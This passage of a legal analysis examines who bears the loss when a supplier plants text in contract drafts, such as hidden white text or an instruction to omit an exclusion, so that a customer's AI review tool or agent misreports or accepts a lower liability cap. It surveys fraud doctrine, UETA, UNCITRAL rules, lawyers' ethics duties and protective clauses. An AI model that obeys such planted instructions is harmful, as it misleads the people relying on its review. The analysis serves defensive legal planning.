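The more serious objection is that a company that reads only a summary takes the risk that the summary is wrong. Section 533 requires justified reliance, and many US courts hold that a party cannot reasonably rely on a statement that contradicts the contract in front of it. Hand's trick caused the company's failure to read, whereas the customer in the AI case may have decided to rely on the summary before the supplier planted anything. However, section 540 of the same Restatement generally excuses the victim of a deliberate lie from investigating it. A supplier that designs text to mislead a review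 tool also has a weak argument that the customer should not have trusted the tool.

The customer may have a better argument in section 160 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. It treats an action intended to stop someone from learning a fact as equivalent to a false statement that the fact does not exist. An instruction to leave an exclusion out of a summary fits that description well, and the customer would not have to show that the instruction itself was a false statement. The strength of the claim would depend on what the supplier planted:

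| Planted text | Customer's best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| White text stating that the cap is twelve months | The supplier hid a false statement from people and aimed it at software | The correct cap was visible in clause 9 |
| A false note in ordinary type | The supplier's own document contained a false statement | A lawyer could have compared the note with clause 9 |
| An instruction to omit the exclusion in clause 17 | The supplier tried to conceal the exclusion | The exclusion was visible on the page |
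| "A balanced allocation of risk" | The phrase was misleading | It is an opinion, and honest contracts contain it too |

If a court accepted one of these arguments, it could cancel the contract or award damages. Section 166 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts also allows a court to reform the contract when one party lies about "the contents or effect of a writing". The court in Hand's case cited that section with approval but noted that Michigan's courts had never relied on it. Reformation would give the customer the twelve-month cap that the supplier asserted in its planted text, although the supplier never meant to offer it.

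A customer whose AI misunderstood an honestly written clause has a much weaker case. In *Hoover et al. v. Reilly et al* (1870), the Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that a party who had read and signed an agreement could not have it reformed on the ground that he had misunderstood its legal effect. Modern American law is more flexible when both parties make the same mistake, but here only the customer's AI misread the clause.

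The customer would also have to prove that the planted text, rather than an ordinary error, caused the wrong report. It should keep the supplier's original file, the question, the answer and the model's version number. It could then ask the model the same question many times, with and without the planted text, and compare the answers.

Lawyers writing about planted text do not report a court decision on a contract misread because of it. The closest cases Bush and Gray describe are the Connecticut and Brazilian sanctions and a 2025 Massachusetts lawsuit, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*. The sanctions enforced duties owed to the court, and a supplier does not owe those duties to a customer. The lawsuit is over the alleged use of prompt injection to extract trade secrets.

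Nogacki considers Polish law well suited to a case involving a manipulated tool. Article 86 of the Polish Civil Code lets a party escape a contract induced by fraud even if the resulting error was not material. Article 72 makes a party liable for negotiating contrary to good customs. He acknowledges that nobody has yet applied these rules to such a case.

He also suggests that American courts could treat the use of planted text as unconscionable. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a term that is unfair both in how a party obtained it and in what it requires. Courts rarely apply it to protect a business that has its own lawyers, and a two-month cap is not extreme, so fraud is the more promising claim.

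### When software acts for a party

If the customer's AI agent sends or accepts a draft itself, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) largely rules out the defence that the agent agreed to the lower cap and nobody at the company did. Every US state except New York has enacted UETA.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, including an act carried out by the person's software. The customer therefore cannot treat its agent as a third party, but it can still show that an intruder sent the acceptance. Section 9 also separates who sent a message from the message's legal effect, so the customer can admit that its agent accepted the cap and still argue that the supplier obtained the acceptance by fraud.

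Section 10 deals with changes and errors in records sent between the parties. Michigan adopted it in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000). It has three main rules:

- If the parties agreed on a security procedure and only one followed it, that party can escape the effect of a change or error that the other would have detected by following it too.
- An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software can undo it if the software gave no chance to correct it. The individual must give prompt notice, return or destroy anything received as the other side instructs, and not have benefited from it.
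- In all other cases, the parties' contract and the ordinary law apply, including the law of mistake.

Suppose the parties agree to check a hash of every draft. The customer sends a draft with a twelve-month cap, along with the draft's hash. An intruder changes the cap to two months in transit, and the supplier signs without checking. The customer can then reject the altered version. The rule does not help with planted text, because the supplier's file arrives exactly as sent and the error occurs later, inside the customer's tool. The customer would then have to argue fraud or mistake.

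The United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7 (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they don't, the article attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, limits this rule. The other party cannot rely on an action by the system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The guide lists third-party interference as a possible cause of such actions.

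If the supplier plants text that makes the customer's agent accept a two-month cap, the supplier clearly knows that the customer did not expect the acceptance. The customer must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the acceptance, which may become harder as prompt injection becomes better known, particularly if the vendor's documentation warned about it. If an outsider planted the text and the supplier knew nothing, article 8 probably gives the customer no protection.

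The Model Law covers systems that form or perform contracts, so it probably doesn't cover a tool that only summarises a draft for a lawyer, who then signs it.

Not all recent legislation includes a rule like article 8. Mauritius's Parliament passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* in May 2026, though the government still had to set a starting date. Under the Act, contracts formed by automated systems are valid even if no human reviewed them, and people can withdraw their own input errors in some cases. The Act leaves other errors to other law, as UETA does. It also requires each party to provide electronically negotiated terms "in a clear and accessible manner". A supplier would have difficulty arguing that a term in white text meets this requirement.

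### What lawyers owe each other and their clients

The American Bar Association's Model Rules apply to lawyers in a US state only as far as that state has adopted them. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone else while representing a client. Nogacki points out that the rule's commentary extends this to statements that are partly true but misleading. A lawyer who plants a false note might argue that only a machine was meant to read it. That defence is weaker under Rule 8.4(c), which prohibits dishonesty, fraud and deceit in general.

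Lawyers generally need not volunteer facts that would help the other side, but clerical errors are an exception. In Informal Opinion 86-1518 (1986), the American Bar Association advised that a lawyer who notices that the other side has accidentally left an agreed term out of the final contract should point it out. The same reasoning would apply if a supplier's lawyer noticed that the customer's AI assistant had accidentally changed "twelve" to "two".

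Bush and Gray warn that a lawyer who fails to screen incoming documents or check important AI output may breach the duties of competence (Rule 1.1) and supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3). If carelessness by the customer's lawyer causes the $700,000 loss, the customer may also have a malpractice claim against the lawyer's firm.

In Opinion 705, issued in February 2025, the Texas Professional Ethics Committee told lawyers to understand the generative AI they use and to verify its output. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a large set. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a sample with no altered contracts doesn't show how the tool handles text planted by an attacker. A lawyer who relies on Opinion 512 should include some deliberately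 altered contracts in the sample.

### What the parties can agree beforehand

Nogacki recommends a clause in which each side states whether it uses AI to review documents, agrees to treat the other's documents as untrusted, and promises not to include text addressed to automated systems. If the other side broke that promise, the customer could sue for breach of contract without having to prove fraud.

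A promise about text "addressed to automated systems" would not cover a false note addressed to nobody or a font that displays the wrong digit. The parties should also promise that their files contain no hidden text meant to influence a reader and no false statements about the contract's terms. If they agree to treat documents as untrusted, the supplier might argue that the customer had no right to rely on them. The parties should therefore state that screening files is a precaution and does not excuse planting text.

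Planted text takes effect during negotiations, so a promise that covers only later documents comes too late. The parties can put the promise in the confidentiality agreement they sign before exchanging drafts, or each side can guarantee in the final contract that its earlier drafts complied with it.

The customer should check the supplier's draft for a non-reliance clause, which states that the customer did not rely on any statement outside the contract. Delaware courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses if they are clear, even to block some fraud claims. The customer should ask for an exception for planted text and undisclosed changes.

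The parties should also state which file is authoritative. They could name the final signed PDF, record its hash, and agree that only text visible on its pages forms part of the contract. If they also produce a shorter version for AI review, the supplier should guarantee that it contains every operative term. Otherwise the AI could review the short version correctly and still miss an exclusion found only in the full one. In states that have enacted UETA, the parties can name the hash check as their security procedure so that the first rule in section 10 applies.

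Companies whose agents negotiate with each other can adapt a European Law Institute draft. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer several ways to allocate the risk of an agent's "unexpected outcome". The institute had not adopted the draft when they circulated it in May 2026.

The choice between the options could decide who bears the $700,000. Under the first, the customer is not responsible for any action that exceeds the limits set in the contract. If the contract limits the customer's agent to caps of at least twelve months' fees, the customer can reject a two-month cap. A second option lets the customer object to an unreasonable action, but the result appears to depend on both parties agreeing, so a dishonest supplier could refuse. A third requires prompt notice, so a customer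 that discovers the low cap only after an outage may be too late. The customer should therefore choose the first option and add a term that no party can rely on an action caused by text that party planted.

### Claims against the vendor

A customer that cannot recover from the supplier may seek compensation from the vendor of its AI tool. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, so the contract with the vendor matters most. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a customer that pays $60,000 a year for the tool could recover at most $60,000 of its $700,000 loss, even if the vendor was at fault.

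A vendor is unlikely to guarantee that planted text will never mislead its model. It is more reasonable to expect the vendor to accept a higher liability limit for failures within its control, such as letting the tool edit a clause the lawyer did not select, skipping a required approval or leaving a known flaw unfixed. The customer should ask for a separate limit for these failures, based on the value of the contracts the tool handles instead of the price of the software.

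The vendor should also have to report security incidents quickly and preserve the relevant prompts and logs. Bush and Gray recommend that a company's incident plan cover preserving these records and giving any notice its insurer requires. Without the records, the customer may be unable to show whether the supplier's text, the vendor's software or its own lawyer's oversight caused the loss.
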